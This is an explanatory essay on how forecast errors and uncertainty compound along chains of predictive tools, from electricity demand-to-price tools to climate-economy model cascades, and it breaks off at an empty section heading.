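# How errors compound when AI-built predictive tools feed one another

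## What does it mean for predictive tools to feed one another?

A predictive tool is a program that turns inputs into a forecast or estimate of something not yet observed, such as tomorrow's temperature or next month's hospital admissions. Many take their inputs from other predictive tools, so an error in one tool's output enters the next tool's input. People have worked with linked forecasts for decades. AI systems now write such programs too, so people can end up using a chain of tools that no person designed.

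### Temperature, demand and price

An electricity supplier that wants to predict tomorrow evening's wholesale price might use three tools. The first forecasts the temperature. The second uses that temperature, the hour and the day of the week to forecast how much electricity people will use. The third uses the demand forecast to forecast the price. In this example, the first two tools are AI-built, meaning that an AI system produced most of their code or model design. This is already close to practice. In *TimeRSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote programs around ready-made forecasting models for 198 separate tasks, which include forecasting temperature and, through the public collection *fev-bench* (2025), electricity demand and price.

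The three tools form a chain, in which each tool after the first uses the output of an earlier one. Upstream means nearer the start of the chain, and downstream means nearer its final output, so the demand tool is downstream of the temperature tool and upstream of the price tool. The composite is the whole set of connected tools, judged by its final output. If a bad price forecast leads a supplier to buy too little power, the composite has failed, whichever tool caused the error.

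Predictive tools form a loop when one tool's output returns, through other tools, to its own input. Most households pay a fixed tariff, so demand hardly reacts to the wholesale price in the short run, as *Deep Distributional Time Series Models* (2020) points out. Forecasts therefore pass only from the demand tool to the price tool. But if factories and car chargers cut their use whenever the forecast price is high, the demand tool also needs the price forecast, which creates a loop. For markets where demand reacts strongly to price, one remedy in *Statistical electricity price forecasting* (2023) is to model demand as a function of price.

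Chains like this one are common among human-built tools. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) runs a daily public test of forecasts for six European market zones. Every model must forecast the next day before the market's noon deadline, and the price models receive the grid operators' demand forecast as an input. Over the first thirty-two days, from early October 2026, outside inputs cut the price error of seven general-purpose forecasting models by 15 to 34 percent compared with using past prices alone. Weather inputs helped those models much less with demand, with effects ranging from a 13 percent fall in error to a 4 percent rise, because daily and weekly habits already explain most of the demand curve. In another model, weather inputs raised the demand error by 31 percent because a regression fitted to only 28 days of data extrapolated badly. An upstream forecast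 can therefore fail to improve the downstream one, or make it worse. These results cover only one autumn month, however, and weather inputs may help more in a cold January, when heating would tie demand more closely to temperature.

### Error, uncertainty and bias

An error is the difference between the forecast and what happened in one case, calculated as forecast minus outcome. If the temperature tool gives 2 °C for 6 p.m. and the thermometer shows 0 °C, the error is +2 °C. Uncertainty is the spread of possible errors before the outcome is known. Nobody can compute tomorrow's error today, but past errors show how wide the spread tends to be.

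The usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation. For example, the temperature errors on five days might be +1, −2, 0, +2 and −1 °C, which average zero. Their squares are 1, 4, 0, 4 and 1, which average 2. The standard deviation is the square root of 2, or about 1.4 °C.

If every forecast is two degrees higher, the errors become +3, 0, +2, +4 and +1 °C. They scatter around their own average exactly as before, so the standard deviation is still 1.4 °C, but the average error, called bias, is now +2 °C. A forecaster who has noticed the bias can subtract it, which is impossible with scatter. Over a whole winter the scatter partly cancels, but uncorrected bias makes the temperatures fed to the demand tool two degrees too warm on average, so the tool underestimates heating for months. Common accuracy scores combine both kinds of error into one figure, which is why Genov and colleagues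 publish bias separately.

### Confidence that matches the record

A forecast can include an estimate of its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) uses the standard teaching example, in which a model outputs an average and a standard deviation instead of a single value. A user can turn these into a 95% interval, a range meant to contain the true value 95 times in 100. If the errors have no bias and follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of zero, so a forecast of 2 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C gives an interval from −1 to 5 °C.

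We can check whether an interval's label is accurate by measuring coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval. If the evening temperature falls inside on 95 evenings out of 100, coverage is 95%. The count varies a little by chance. Over 100 unrelated evenings, a tool with correctly sized 95% intervals would usually score between 91 and 99, so a count of 70 is cause for alarm but 93 is not.

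Calibration is the broader property of stated confidence matching how often predictions come true. A calibrated tool's 50% intervals contain half of the outcomes, and when it predicts a 20% chance of frost for an evening, frost follows about one time in five. A tool is overconfident if its intervals are too narrow and underconfident if they are too wide.

Accuracy is a separate matter, as two invented temperature tools show. Both have normal errors and no bias.

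| Tool | Standard deviation of its errors | Stated 95% interval | Evenings in 100 inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but overconfident | 1 °C | forecast ± 1 °C | about 68 |
| Vague but well calibrated | 4 °C | forecast ± 8 °C | about 95 |

The first tool gives far better forecasts, with a typical error a quarter the size of the second's. Yet a grid planner who trusts its intervals will see temperatures fall outside them on about 32 evenings in 100, when the planner expected five. The second tool's intervals are calibrated but nearly useless, since a range of sixteen degrees covers both a mild evening and a hard frost. Anyone with the first tool's past record could double the width of its intervals and have a tool that is both accurate and calibrated. A downstream program that receives only today's output can't make this correction because it doesn't have that record.

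A single score that rewards both accuracy and calibration can hide a loss of calibration, because a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh it. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) used a score of this type in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* to judge AI-written forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions.

### What crosses the handover

At each link, one tool passes its prediction to the next, and the prediction can take several forms. The figures below are again illustrative and assume a demand tool that forecasts 30 gigawatts (GW) for 6 p.m.

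| Form | Example | What the price tool can work out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 30 GW | The price at exactly that demand | Any measure of spread |
| Interval | 95% between 26 and 34 GW | A rough range of prices | Which values inside the range are likelier, and how far outside it demand might go |
| Full distribution for each hour | A probability for every level of demand at 6 p.m., and another set for 7 p.m. | The average price and the chance of a price spike in each hour | Whether high demand at 6 p.m. tends to continue at 7 p.m. |
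| Set of simulated cases | 200 possible evenings, each a complete sequence of hours | All of the above, and the chance of a long or steep peak | Outcomes too rare to appear among the 200 |

*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) works out which of these forms can be converted into which others. Simple counting and averaging turn simulated cases into distributions, intervals or single numbers. The reverse requires assumptions from outside the forecast, because infinitely many patterns of joint behavior fit the same hourly distributions. For example, suppose demand has a 50% chance of being high at 6 p.m. and a 50% chance of being high at 7 p.m. The chance that both hours are high is 50% if they always move together, 25% if they are unrelated, and zero if exactly one of them is always high. The hourly distributions are the same in all three cases, so a price tool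 that receives only those distributions cannot distinguish a brief spike from a long, expensive peak. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) makes the same point about steep rises in demand and long periods of high demand, and compares ways of generating 200 simulated paths to recover them.

Practice lags behind this. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) reports that no more than 15% of the indexed articles on electricity price forecasting dealt with intervals or distributions, and even fewer with whole paths. Perez-Diaz and colleagues found that two-thirds of the general-purpose forecasting models they surveyed gave only single numbers or hour-by-hour distributions from a fixed mathematical family. Richer output also takes more computation. Amazon's Chronos model produced simulated paths. Its successors switched to quantiles, the values that an outcome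 stays below with a given probability, and became faster and more accurate. The AI-written programs of Liu and colleagues also output quantiles, nine of them from the 10% to the 90% level, which leaves out the details of the lowest and highest tenths of the distribution.

Simulating cases is an established method for the first link of the chain, from temperature to demand. Forecasters run many temperature scenarios through a demand model one at a time and collect the results into a distribution. *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand* (2024) lists this technique among the three main approaches in the field. The link from demand to price shows most clearly what is lost without simulated cases or a similar method.

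### The cost of a single number

Suppose demand will be either 29 or 31 GW on one evening and either 25 or 35 GW on another, with equal chances in each case. The average is 30 GW both times, so a demand tool that passes on only the average gives the price tool the same input for both evenings. Suppose also that the price per megawatt-hour is €60 at 25 GW, €84 at 29, €92 at 30, €102 at 31 and €200 at 35. Given an input of 30, the price tool outputs €92 for both evenings, but the true average price is €93 on the first and €130 on the second.

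The gap arises because the price curve bends upward. Cheap power stations run first and expensive ones last, so the price climbs more steeply as demand rises, and demand above the forecast adds more to the bill than an equal shortfall takes off. On the second evening, the price forecast is therefore biased low even though the demand forecast is right on average. The price tool cannot correct for this bias or put a sound interval around its forecast, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two evenings.

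Uniejewski and Ziel (2025), in *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*, give a similar example using the demand left over after wind and solar power. A fixed 30 GW gives a price of €92, while a spread of outcomes centered on 30 GW gives an average price of about €122. They then tested the idea on a human-built chain, using German market data from 2015 to 2023. The public forecasts of demand, wind and solar output are single numbers, so they rebuilt a distribution around each forecast from a year of past errors and fed its quantiles to the price models. The typical error of a simple price model, weighted toward large errors, fell from €26.86 to €23.92 per megawatt-hour. The error of a model with over 200 inputs fell from €24.17 to €22.75.

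A good part of that gain came from the bend in the price curve rather than from knowing the uncertainty. As a control, Uniejewski and Ziel gave the simple model bent versions of the same single numbers, with no information about errors, and its miss fell to €25.67. Distributions whose width barely changed from day to day hardly helped; the best of them lowered the miss only to €26.63. The useful distributions varied in width with the level of the forecast, and the price models most often used their extreme quantiles, which a nine-quantile handover omits. Even these distributions contained no information about how predictable the weather was on the particular day. An upstream tool could supply that information, but the experiment does not show how much it would help.

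### Three questions about the composite

Much of the research on uncertainty deals with one model at a time. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey of software built around language models, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish estimating and calibrating uncertainty from studying what happens to it as it passes between components. They found no earlier survey organized around the second topic. When predictive tools feed one another, the uncertainty passed between them raises three questions.

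The first question is how miscalibration builds up. A slightly overconfident temperature tool could make the price forecast slightly or badly overconfident, and sound intervals at every link may not be enough to make the price forecast's interval sound. The second is whether anyone can track the build-up, either by carrying uncertainty through to the price forecast or by tracing a bad price back to the tool that caused it. The third is who is responsible if the supplier loses money and each of the three tools came from a different developer, or from an AI system acting on a developer's instructions.

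Climate modeling is a useful precedent. For decades, its researchers have fed uncertain results from emissions models into climate models, and the results of those into damage models. They call the way uncertainty builds up along the chain the "cascade of uncertainty." People built these chains slowly and documented many of the links, so the chains show what careful specialists could and could not track before AI systems began to write the tools.

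## What has climate science learned about uncertainty in long chains of models?

Climate researchers who want to predict how warming will affect a particular farm or river usually work through a chain of six stages that ends in a decision. These chains are built by people rather than AI. A power supplier in the electricity chain learns the next day whether the price fell within its predicted interval, but climate researchers can't check a forecast for the 2080s until that decade arrives.

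### From emissions to a local decision

| Stage | What it passes on | Uncertainty it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Society and emissions | Yearly greenhouse gas emissions, under assumptions about population, growth and energy | What people will choose to do decades from now |
| Gas concentrations | The amount of each gas in the air | How much carbon the land and oceans will absorb |
| Global climate model | Temperature and rainfall on a coarse grid | How strongly the climate responds, and how it varies naturally |
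| Regional detail | Local weather, corrected for known biases | Whether today's biases will stay the same in a warmer climate |
| Impact model | River flow, crop yield or another local effect | Missing processes, wrong settings and poor local data |
| Local decision | A dam height, a well site, a choice of crop | How people will adapt and how much harm they will accept |

New and Hulme (2000), in *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios*, ran the first four stages for the United Kingdom. They began with four emissions scenarios, which describe plausible futures with no probabilities attached, and assumed that all four were equally likely. An emulator, a fast substitute for a slower model, converted the emissions into gas concentrations and then into global warming. They varied its most important setting, climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide),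 from 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C the most likely. Fourteen simulations from seven global models then supplied the local temperature and rainfall change for each degree of global warming, and a random term represented natural variability.

New and Hulme used Monte Carlo simulation: they drew a random value for each of these stages, calculated the result, and repeated the process 50,000 times to build a distribution of outcomes. For the 2080s, all of the temperature outcomes for Scotland and eastern England fell outside the range of natural variability, but only about half of the winter rainfall outcomes did. The shape of the distribution depended mainly on the fourteen global simulations. Eight of those came from one British model, which supplied 57% of the draws because its developers had run it more often.

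The form in which one model's output is passed to the next matters in climate science, as it does between electricity tools. *Climate change impacts on groundwater hydrology* (Refsgaard, Sonnenborg and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of correcting climate model output before it enters a water model. One adjusts past weather records by the average change that the climate model predicts for each month. The other rescales the climate model's own future weather. Only the second preserves changes in how much rainfall varies from year to year. In a Danish study of irrigation needs for 2071–2100, the first method significantly underestimated those needs, because the average change contains no information about runs of dry years.

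### An explosion, a cascade or a slump

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Aggregation and the Cascade of Uncertainty*, from its 2001 report, traces the term "cascade of uncertainty" to a 1983 chapter by the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, and "uncertainty explosion" to a 1993 article by Ann Henderson-Sellers.

Henderson-Sellers, in *An Antipodean Climate of Uncertainty?*, argued that the overall range of projections must grow as long as every stage has some uncertainty, but added that nobody knew by how much. She wrote of an "explosion, cascade or slump." Two reviewers of her draft disagreed about whether the impact models were more or less uncertain than the climate models.

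In 2001 the IPCC noted that when researchers fed the highest and lowest climate projections into impact models, the range of possible impacts commonly became too wide to be useful for planning. It added that nobody had yet combined the separate probability distributions for emissions, concentrations, climate, impacts and monetary damages in one calculation. By 2007 the IPCC could cite studies of the full chain from emissions to regional climate. But in 2016 Refsgaard and colleagues still knew of no study that had quantified every source of uncertainty from emissions to changes in water. In *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty*, Smith, Wilby and colleagues (2018) consider a complete analysis unattainable because even the largest international projects cannot run every combination of models.

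### Why multiplying the extremes misleads

Part of the apparent explosion in uncertainty came from how researchers combined their ranges. The IPCC's *Risk assessment approaches* explains that most impact studies treated every value in a projected range as equally likely. Several Australian river studies did the same with a range that was the product of two others, global warming and the local change per degree of warming. The Australian climate researcher Roger Jones was among those who pointed out the mistake. When he drew random values from both ranges and multiplied them, the results clustered toward the middle.

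An invented farm shows the size of the effect. Suppose that its extra need for irrigation water is the product of three uncertain quantities:

- global warming, between 1 and 3 °C
- local warming per degree of global warming, between 0.5 and 1.5 °C
- extra water per degree of local warming, between 2 and 6%

Suppose also that every value within each range is equally likely and that the three quantities are unrelated. The middle values give 2 × 1 × 4 = 8% more water. The table compares three ways to put a range around that figure.

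| Method | Extra water needed | Share of outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the three lowest values, then the three highest | 1 to 27% | 100% |
| Multiply the ends of the three 90% ranges | 1.3 to 24.4% | about 99.9% |
| Find the 90% range of the product | 2.8 to 16.3% | 90% |

The correct 90% range is about half as wide as the extreme range. A need close to 27% requires all three quantities to be near their maximums, and the chance that all three fall in the top tenth of their ranges is one in a thousand. Even a need above 20% has a probability of about 1.2%. The calculation in the middle row can mislead anyone who connects predictive tools. If a program multiplies the ends of the three inputs' 90% intervals and keeps the 90% label, the final interval is far too wide, so the chain is underconfident even though each input is calibrated.

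The narrower range depends on its assumptions, however. If high values of the three quantities always occurred together, the correct 90% range would be 1.3 to 24.4%. The ends of ranges are also rarely hard limits. The IPCC drew the range covered by existing models inside a wider range of expert judgment, and drew that inside a still wider range that nobody can fully identify, since experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. New and Hulme cite a survey in which 16 leading American climate scientists gave their own ranges for climate sensitivity. Most gave a figure between 4 and 7 °C as the value that sensitivity had only a 5% chance of exceeding, while the IPCC's range stopped at 4.5 °C.

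Some researchers reject using probabilities at the top of the chain. Jones (2003), in *Managing Climate Change Risks*, reports an argument by Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic that nobody can assign probabilities to the social and economic changes behind emissions, or therefore to anything that follows from those emissions. Schneider replied that policymakers who receive no probabilities will make up their own. *The uncertainty cascade in model fusion* (2017) describes the same difficulty in chains of environmental models generally, where much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and does not behave like random variation.

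A probability distribution for emissions in 2080 cannot be calibrated like a temperature forecast, because there is no record of past cases. Giving only a range does not avoid the problem, since its users still have to decide how much weight to give its extremes. The most defensible practice is to state the assumed probabilities and rerun the chain with different ones, as New and Hulme did, and to place more trust in results that hold up under the change.

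### Which stage matters most

Diagrams of the cascade usually show a pyramid that widens at every level, which suggests that each stage adds a similar amount of uncertainty. In 2014 the climate scientist Ed Hawkins checked this in Climate Lab Book's *The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections*, using data from CMIP5, a set of simulations in which research groups ran their own models with the same emissions pathways. His pyramid has three layers: the choice of pathway, the choice of climate model, and natural variability.

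The layers of uncertainty differed in size, and their order changed with time. For global temperature in 2016–2035, the choice of emissions pathway mattered far less than the choice of model. By the end of the century, the pathway tended to matter most because differences in emissions had accumulated for decades. Hawkins's plot understates natural variability, since many groups had run each pathway only once, and it covers only global temperature. He expected variability to matter more for individual regions. He also suggested that uncertainty about some impacts, such as heat stress, might shrink when researchers consider several weather variables together.

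The ranking also depends on which future scenarios the researchers include. The IPCC's 2001 projections ranged from 1.4 to 5.8 °C of warming between 1990 and 2100. Emissions and climate response contributed about equally to that range, according to *Projections of future climate change* (2020).

Further down the chain, the largest source of uncertainty depends on what is being predicted. Refsgaard and colleagues brought together a series of Danish studies of rivers and groundwater. In one, researchers built six models of the Lejre area that differed only in how they represented the underground geology. All six matched past measurements about equally well. The researchers then combined these with 11 climate models to predict conditions in 2071–2100. The choice of climate model affected predictions of river flow and groundwater levels more than the choice of geological model did. But for capture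 zones, the areas of ground from which wells draw their water, geology mattered most and the choice of climate model made almost no difference.

A second site, Ristrup, gave a similar result. The groundwater model's grid size affected the capture zones there most, followed by the level of geological detail and then the climate model. At Silkeborg, researchers estimated the groundwater levels that occur once in 50 or 100 years. Natural variability accounted for 60 to 75% of the uncertainty, climate models for 20 to 35%, and correcting the climate models' biases for about 5%. Refsgaard and colleagues conclude that there is no general ranking of uncertainty sources, although natural variability and climate models often come first. The evidence on capture zones comes from only two Danish sites.

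The Lejre study also shows how an incomplete analysis can create false confidence. If a water company had run all 11 climate models through a single geological model, the 11 maps of the capture zone would have been nearly identical, and the company could easily have taken this agreement as a sign of reliability. But the maps would have agreed because the company varied only the climate model, which barely affects the capture zone, and kept the same geological model, which affects it much more.

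### Starting from the decision

If the important stage depends on the question, it makes sense to start with the question. *Robust adaptation to climate change* (Wilby and Dessai, 2010) draws the cascade as a pyramid that widens from future society down to the local response, but proposes working in the opposite direction. A planner first sets out the local problem and the available options, then asks which climate changes would make an option fail. "No-regret" options, which bring benefits whatever the climate does, need no precise forecast. CCORAL's *Making robust decisions*, part of a planning tool for Caribbean governments, similarly recommends using climate models to set upper and lower bounds for testing, and choosing options that perform well across the whole range even if they are not the best in any single future.

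In an earlier study, *Analysing the risk of climate change using an irrigation demand model*, Jones (2000) applied the method to a real farm, a pasture in northern Victoria, Australia, whose water right allowed 12 million liters per hectare a year. He defined the critical point as the climate in which the farm would need more than that in half of all years, assuming the farmer could not adapt beyond it. He then used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate when climate change might cause the farm to reach it. Although the range of possible climates was very wide, the results gave a fairly clear timetable. They indicated that the farm would need some adaptation by 2030 but would not approach the critical point until 2050.

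Jones later argued that the chance of crossing a threshold depends much less on the input assumptions than the "most likely" outcome does. We can test this claim on the invented farm. If the farm can find only 4% more water, its chance of falling short is 84% when the three quantities are unrelated and 71% when they always rise and fall together, so it should prepare either way. If it can find 20% more, the same change of assumption raises the chance from 1.2% to 14%, which might well change the decision. The approach therefore works best for thresholds that the farm will probably cross anyway. For rare and severe outcomes, the planner still needs to know how the upstream uncertainties combine.

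Those rare outcomes can matter most. Jones gives the example of a 5% chance of losing a tenth of the world's economic output, which nobody would ignore. The method has other limits. It covers only harms that someone has thought to define, and thresholds shift as people find new ways to cope. Thresholds for things as different as a crop and a storm drain are hard to combine into a national or global figure. A farmer can change crops every season as the climate becomes clearer, but the builder of a dam or bridge has to commit to one design for decades.

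### Current practice

Smith and colleagues sort the methods into three groups and argue that the choice among them should depend on the decision being made. Researchers can analyze as much of the cascade as possible, which takes large teams and a lot of computing. They can bound it by following only the most extreme cases. Or they can "crystallize" it by taking a representative sample at each stage, as weather services do when they must publish a forecast on time.

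Each method has a weakness. A full analysis can overwhelm its users, who may fall back on the average and overlook the extremes. Experts setting bounds may disagree about how extreme a plausible case can be. Samples are often chosen arbitrarily. Bounds suit decisions where failure would be disastrous. British regulators, for example, ask developers of new nuclear plants to consider a "credible maximum" climate scenario. Dams in Québec must withstand either a 10,000-year flood or the largest flood considered possible, depending on their category, though the rule does not explicitly account for climate change.

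Climate economists have a further problem because their chain ends in a money value. They use integrated assessment models, which join the economy, emissions and climate in one calculation and often include climate damages. A common output is the social cost of carbon, the present value of the future damage from one more unit of emissions. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews how these models now deal with uncertainty, using the DICE model as the main example. Cai separates uncertainty about a model's settings, scenarios and structure from risk, which covers random events whose probabilities the modeler can specify.

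Some of the settings have become better known. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a 66% probability that climate sensitivity lies between 2.5 and 4 °C. In New and Hulme's day, the range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C and had no probability attached. Other parts of the chain, such as the economic damage from warming, remain in dispute. The 2016 version of DICE implies fairly low damage even at high temperatures, while the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a formula in which 6 °C of warming destroys half of economic output.

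The rate at which a climate-economy model discounts future welfare is influential and partly a moral choice. The DICE model multiplies the weight of welfare by 0.985 for each year into the future, whereas the economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for 0.999. Welfare a century from now therefore gets 22% of its present weight under the first factor and 90% under the second. No measurement can settle which is right, so Hopster (2021), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty and Policy*, treats moral uncertainty separately from scientific uncertainty. Combining the two in one probability distribution hides a choice that the people using the result may want to make themselves.

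Newer models also include random events in their calculations. Cai and colleagues extended DICE with unpredictable economic growth and tipping points, which are irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. In one version, including five tipping risks that could trigger one another raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. In another set of runs, growth risk and a tipping risk each raised the cost above the DICE figure on their own, but combining them did not raise it further.

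## When does an error grow along a chain, and when does it shrink?

Whether an error grows or shrinks depends mostly on how strongly each tool's output responds to its input. The usual measure of this response is elasticity, the percentage change in output for each 1% change in input. For small errors, the following rule holds:

relative error of output ≈ elasticity × relative error of input + the tool's own relative error

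A tool with an elasticity below 1 damps the errors it receives, and a tool with an elasticity above 1 amplifies them.

In the electricity chain, an error can shrink at one link and grow at the next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an evening demand of 30 GW consists of 6 GW of heating and 24 GW of everything else. If the heating estimate is 10% too high, total demand is 0.6 GW, or 2%, too high, so this link has an elasticity of 0.2. On the price curve from the first section, the price climbs from €84 at 29 GW to €102 at 31 GW, which is nearly 3% for each 1% of demand. The 2% error in demand therefore becomes an error of about 6% in price.

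Multiplying the two elasticities, 0.2 and 2.9, gives about 0.6 for both links together. A 10% error in heating affects the price forecast no more than a 2% error that starts in the demand tool, because the first link shrinks the heating error to a fifth of its size.

Small differences in elasticity matter a lot in longer chains. Suppose each tool adds a random error with a spread of 5%, unrelated to the other tools' errors. We combine unrelated errors by squaring their spreads, adding the squares and taking the square root.

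| Elasticity of every tool | Spread after 1 tool | After 3 tools | After 10 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 14.4% | 258% |

In the damping chain, old errors fade as new ones arrive, so the total error levels off as the chain gets longer. With an elasticity of 1, the spread grows with the square root of the number of tools. In the amplifying chain it grows much faster, although a figure as large as 258% is mainly a sign that the rule no longer applies. Bias builds up faster than scatter. If ten tools with an elasticity of 1 each overestimate by 5%, the final figure is 63% too high. If the tools' errors depend on one another, the total can also be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

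### Where the rule stops working

The rule treats each tool's response as a straight line, which is accurate only near the starting point. Starting from a demand of 30 GW, it gives a price of about €137 at 35 GW, but the price curve gives €200.

It also fails at thresholds. If a program starts a reserve power station whenever forecast demand exceeds 32 GW, an error of 1 GW makes no difference at 29 GW but can reverse the decision at 31.5 GW. Climate-economy models contain thresholds too. In the version of DICE with tipping points that Cai describes, the chance of tipping is zero until the temperature passes a set level, and then rises with further warming. The risk of tipping adds to the social cost of carbon because the event could still be prevented or delayed, so the cost drops as soon as tipping begins.

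A tool can also go wrong when its inputs fall outside the range used to build it. A demand tool fitted to mild winters may respond correctly at 5 °C and wrongly at −15 °C, and nobody could tell this from its past record. Climate economists have measured how much damage such extrapolation can do.

### Uncertainty through six climate-economy models

Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, studied how uncertainty passes through six human-built integrated assessment models: DICE, FUND, GCAM, IGSM, MERGE and WITCH. DICE treats the world as a single region, while IGSM links a 16-region economy to a full earth-system simulation. The researchers varied three inputs that all six models accept: growth in output per person, population growth, and climate sensitivity.

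The larger models are too slow to run thousands of times, so the study used emulators. Each modeling group ran its own model for every combination of five values of each of the three inputs, or 125 runs. Gillingham and colleagues then fitted an equation to each model's results, using the inputs, their squares and their products. For temperature in 2100, these equations reproduced more than 99.5% of the variation between runs. More complicated equations hardly improved the fit.

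Separately, they chose a probability distribution for each input. They gave population growth a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points a year, based on projections from an Austrian research institute. For climate sensitivity, they used a published estimate that combined several lines of evidence. They found no detailed study of the uncertainty in long-run economic growth to 2100, so they surveyed economists. The 13 complete answers gave a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points a year. They then drew one million values from each distribution and ran them through the emulators.

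The table gives the relative spread of each result, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean.

| Quantity in 2100 | Relative spread |
|---|---|
| Economic output | 0.98 |
| Emissions | 0.70 |
| CO2 concentration | 0.28 |
| Radiative forcing | 0.22 |
| Temperature rise | 0.23 |
| Damages | 1.30 |

The uncertainty shrinks to less than a quarter of its starting size and then grows larger than it started. Output starts out uncertain because growth compounds. An extra 1.12 percentage points of growth a year for 90 years makes the economy about 2.7 times as large, whereas an extra 0.22 points of population growth adds only about 22% more people.

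The relative spread shrinks most between emissions and concentration, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. About 390 parts per million were already there in 2010, when the simulated futures begin to diverge. The average for 2100 is 895, so later emissions account for roughly 505. The standard deviation of 247 is 49% of the amount added after 2010 but only 28% of the total. Much of the remaining reduction comes from timing, since fast-growing and slow-growing economies have similar emissions in the early decades and differ most near 2100.

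Radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, rises with the logarithm of concentration, so each doubling adds the same amount. At 895 parts per million, about 3.2 times the preindustrial level, the elasticity is about 0.86, which would reduce the spread from 0.28 to 0.24. Forcing that does not vary with carbon dioxide probably accounts for the further drop to 0.22.

The next step introduces uncertainty about climate sensitivity, yet the relative spread hardly changes. Temperatures respond slowly to forcing, so by 2100 they reflect only part of any difference in sensitivity. When Gillingham and colleagues widened the distribution of climate sensitivity by 50%, the spread of temperatures in 2100 grew by only 19%.

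Uncertainty grows again at the damages step. DICE and WITCH calculate damages as a share of output that rises roughly with the square of temperature, so damages have an elasticity of 1 with respect to output and about 2 with respect to temperature. If output and temperature were unrelated, the first-order rule would give damages a spread of √(0.98² + (2 × 0.23)²), or about 1.08.

The reported figure is 1.30. Some of the gap arises because the errors are too large for the first-order rule to be accurate. An exact formula for multiplying unrelated quantities gives about 1.19, assuming that temperature follows a moderately skewed distribution. Much of the rest may arise because fast growth raises both output and, through emissions, temperature. If output and temperature always rose and fell together, the first-order figure would be 1.44. The comparison is also imperfect because only DICE, FUND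 and WITCH calculate damages, while the other figures are averages over all six models.

Among the three inputs tested, the uncertainty in damages comes mainly from economic growth. A 1% increase in the standard deviation of growth widened the spread of damages by 1.6%, compared with 0.09% for climate sensitivity and 0.07% for population growth. The growth estimates came from 13 economists, so the spread of damages depends heavily on their answers. A better estimate of climate sensitivity would barely narrow it. The comparison did not include uncertainty about the damage formula itself.

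### An accurate emulator with one bad output

The emulators fit the model runs closely, but those runs did not cover the fastest growth rates. The groups had run their models before the growth survey was complete, and the survey turned out to allow faster growth than they had expected to need. Their runs reached only the 83rd percentile of the final distribution, so about one draw in six was higher than any growth rate the emulators had been fitted to.

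To find out whether this mattered, Gillingham and colleagues ran the full FUND model one million times and compared the results with its emulator's. For everything except damages, the average error was 0.3% in the means and 1.2% in the standard deviations. For damages, the errors were 7% and 44%.

A separate test with DICE shows one way extrapolation fails. The temperature emulator worked well up to about two standard deviations above the baseline growth rate, then gave temperatures that were too high. In the full model, an economy growing that fast exhausts its carbon fuels, so still faster growth adds little to emissions, but the emulator's equation contained no such limit.

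The same emulator can therefore be almost perfect for one output and badly wrong for another. If a downstream tool used only FUND's damages, the emulator's accuracy on other outputs would not help. Gillingham and colleagues could discover the problem because FUND is fast enough to run in full. For a slower model, their only evidence would have been the emulator's close fit.

### What similar models cannot reveal

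The study also compared the uncertainty within each model with the differences between models. For temperature in 2100, the standard deviation of the six models' average results was 0.26 °C, compared with 0.95 °C when the uncertain inputs were included. Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement between models would have underestimated it by a factor of almost four.

| Quantity | Standard deviation between models, as a share of the total |
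|---|---|
| Temperature in 2100 | 0.26 |
| Emissions in 2100 | 0.38 |
| Damages in 2100 | 0.45 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020 | 0.80 |

Gillingham and colleagues conclude that uncertain inputs matter more than model structure for everything except the social cost of carbon. Its median was about $18 a ton in DICE, $15 in WITCH and $2 in FUND. The estimates differ mainly because FUND calculates damages differently.

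An important objection to the broader conclusion is that comparing six similar models cannot reveal an error or omission they all share. Gillingham and colleagues note that the models' central projections may agree because modelers have compared and revised them over the years. Three of the six models don't include damages, so the study left out uncertainty about the damage formula. Cai cites later work that compared the climate component of the 2016 version of DICE, a widely used model, with detailed climate models and found it miscalibrated. The study is strong evidence that agreement between models understates uncertainty, but much weaker evidence that their shared structure is sound.

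### When errors average out

Errors can also shrink when a tool adds up many results. CLIMSAVE is a European platform that joins ten simplified models of subjects such as farming, forestry, flooding and water supply. Researchers gave each of its inputs a probability distribution and sampled repeatedly from those distributions. Despite the number of connected models, they found only limited uncertainty in the platform's aggregate outputs.

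Averaging is a likely reason that an error shrinks when regional figures are added together. If 100 regions of equal size each have a 20% error, and those errors are unrelated to one another, the error in their total is only 2%. But a farmer or a town still faces the local 20%, and an error that affects every region alike does not shrink. A small error in the total therefore does not show that the local figures are accurate.

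CLIMSAVE's sampling could detect only uncertainty that its inputs represented. Like the fixed geological model in the Lejre example, a missing process or a faulty connection would have been the same in every run and would not have widened the spread of results. A companion study, *Exploring scenario and model uncertainty in cross-sectoral integrated assessment approaches* (2014), looked for such problems by interviewing the modelers and mapping how their confidence varied across the network. Their confidence depended on how well a model matched past data, the quality of those data, the time and skills available, and how much the modelers trusted one another's work.

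### Steps that succeed or fail

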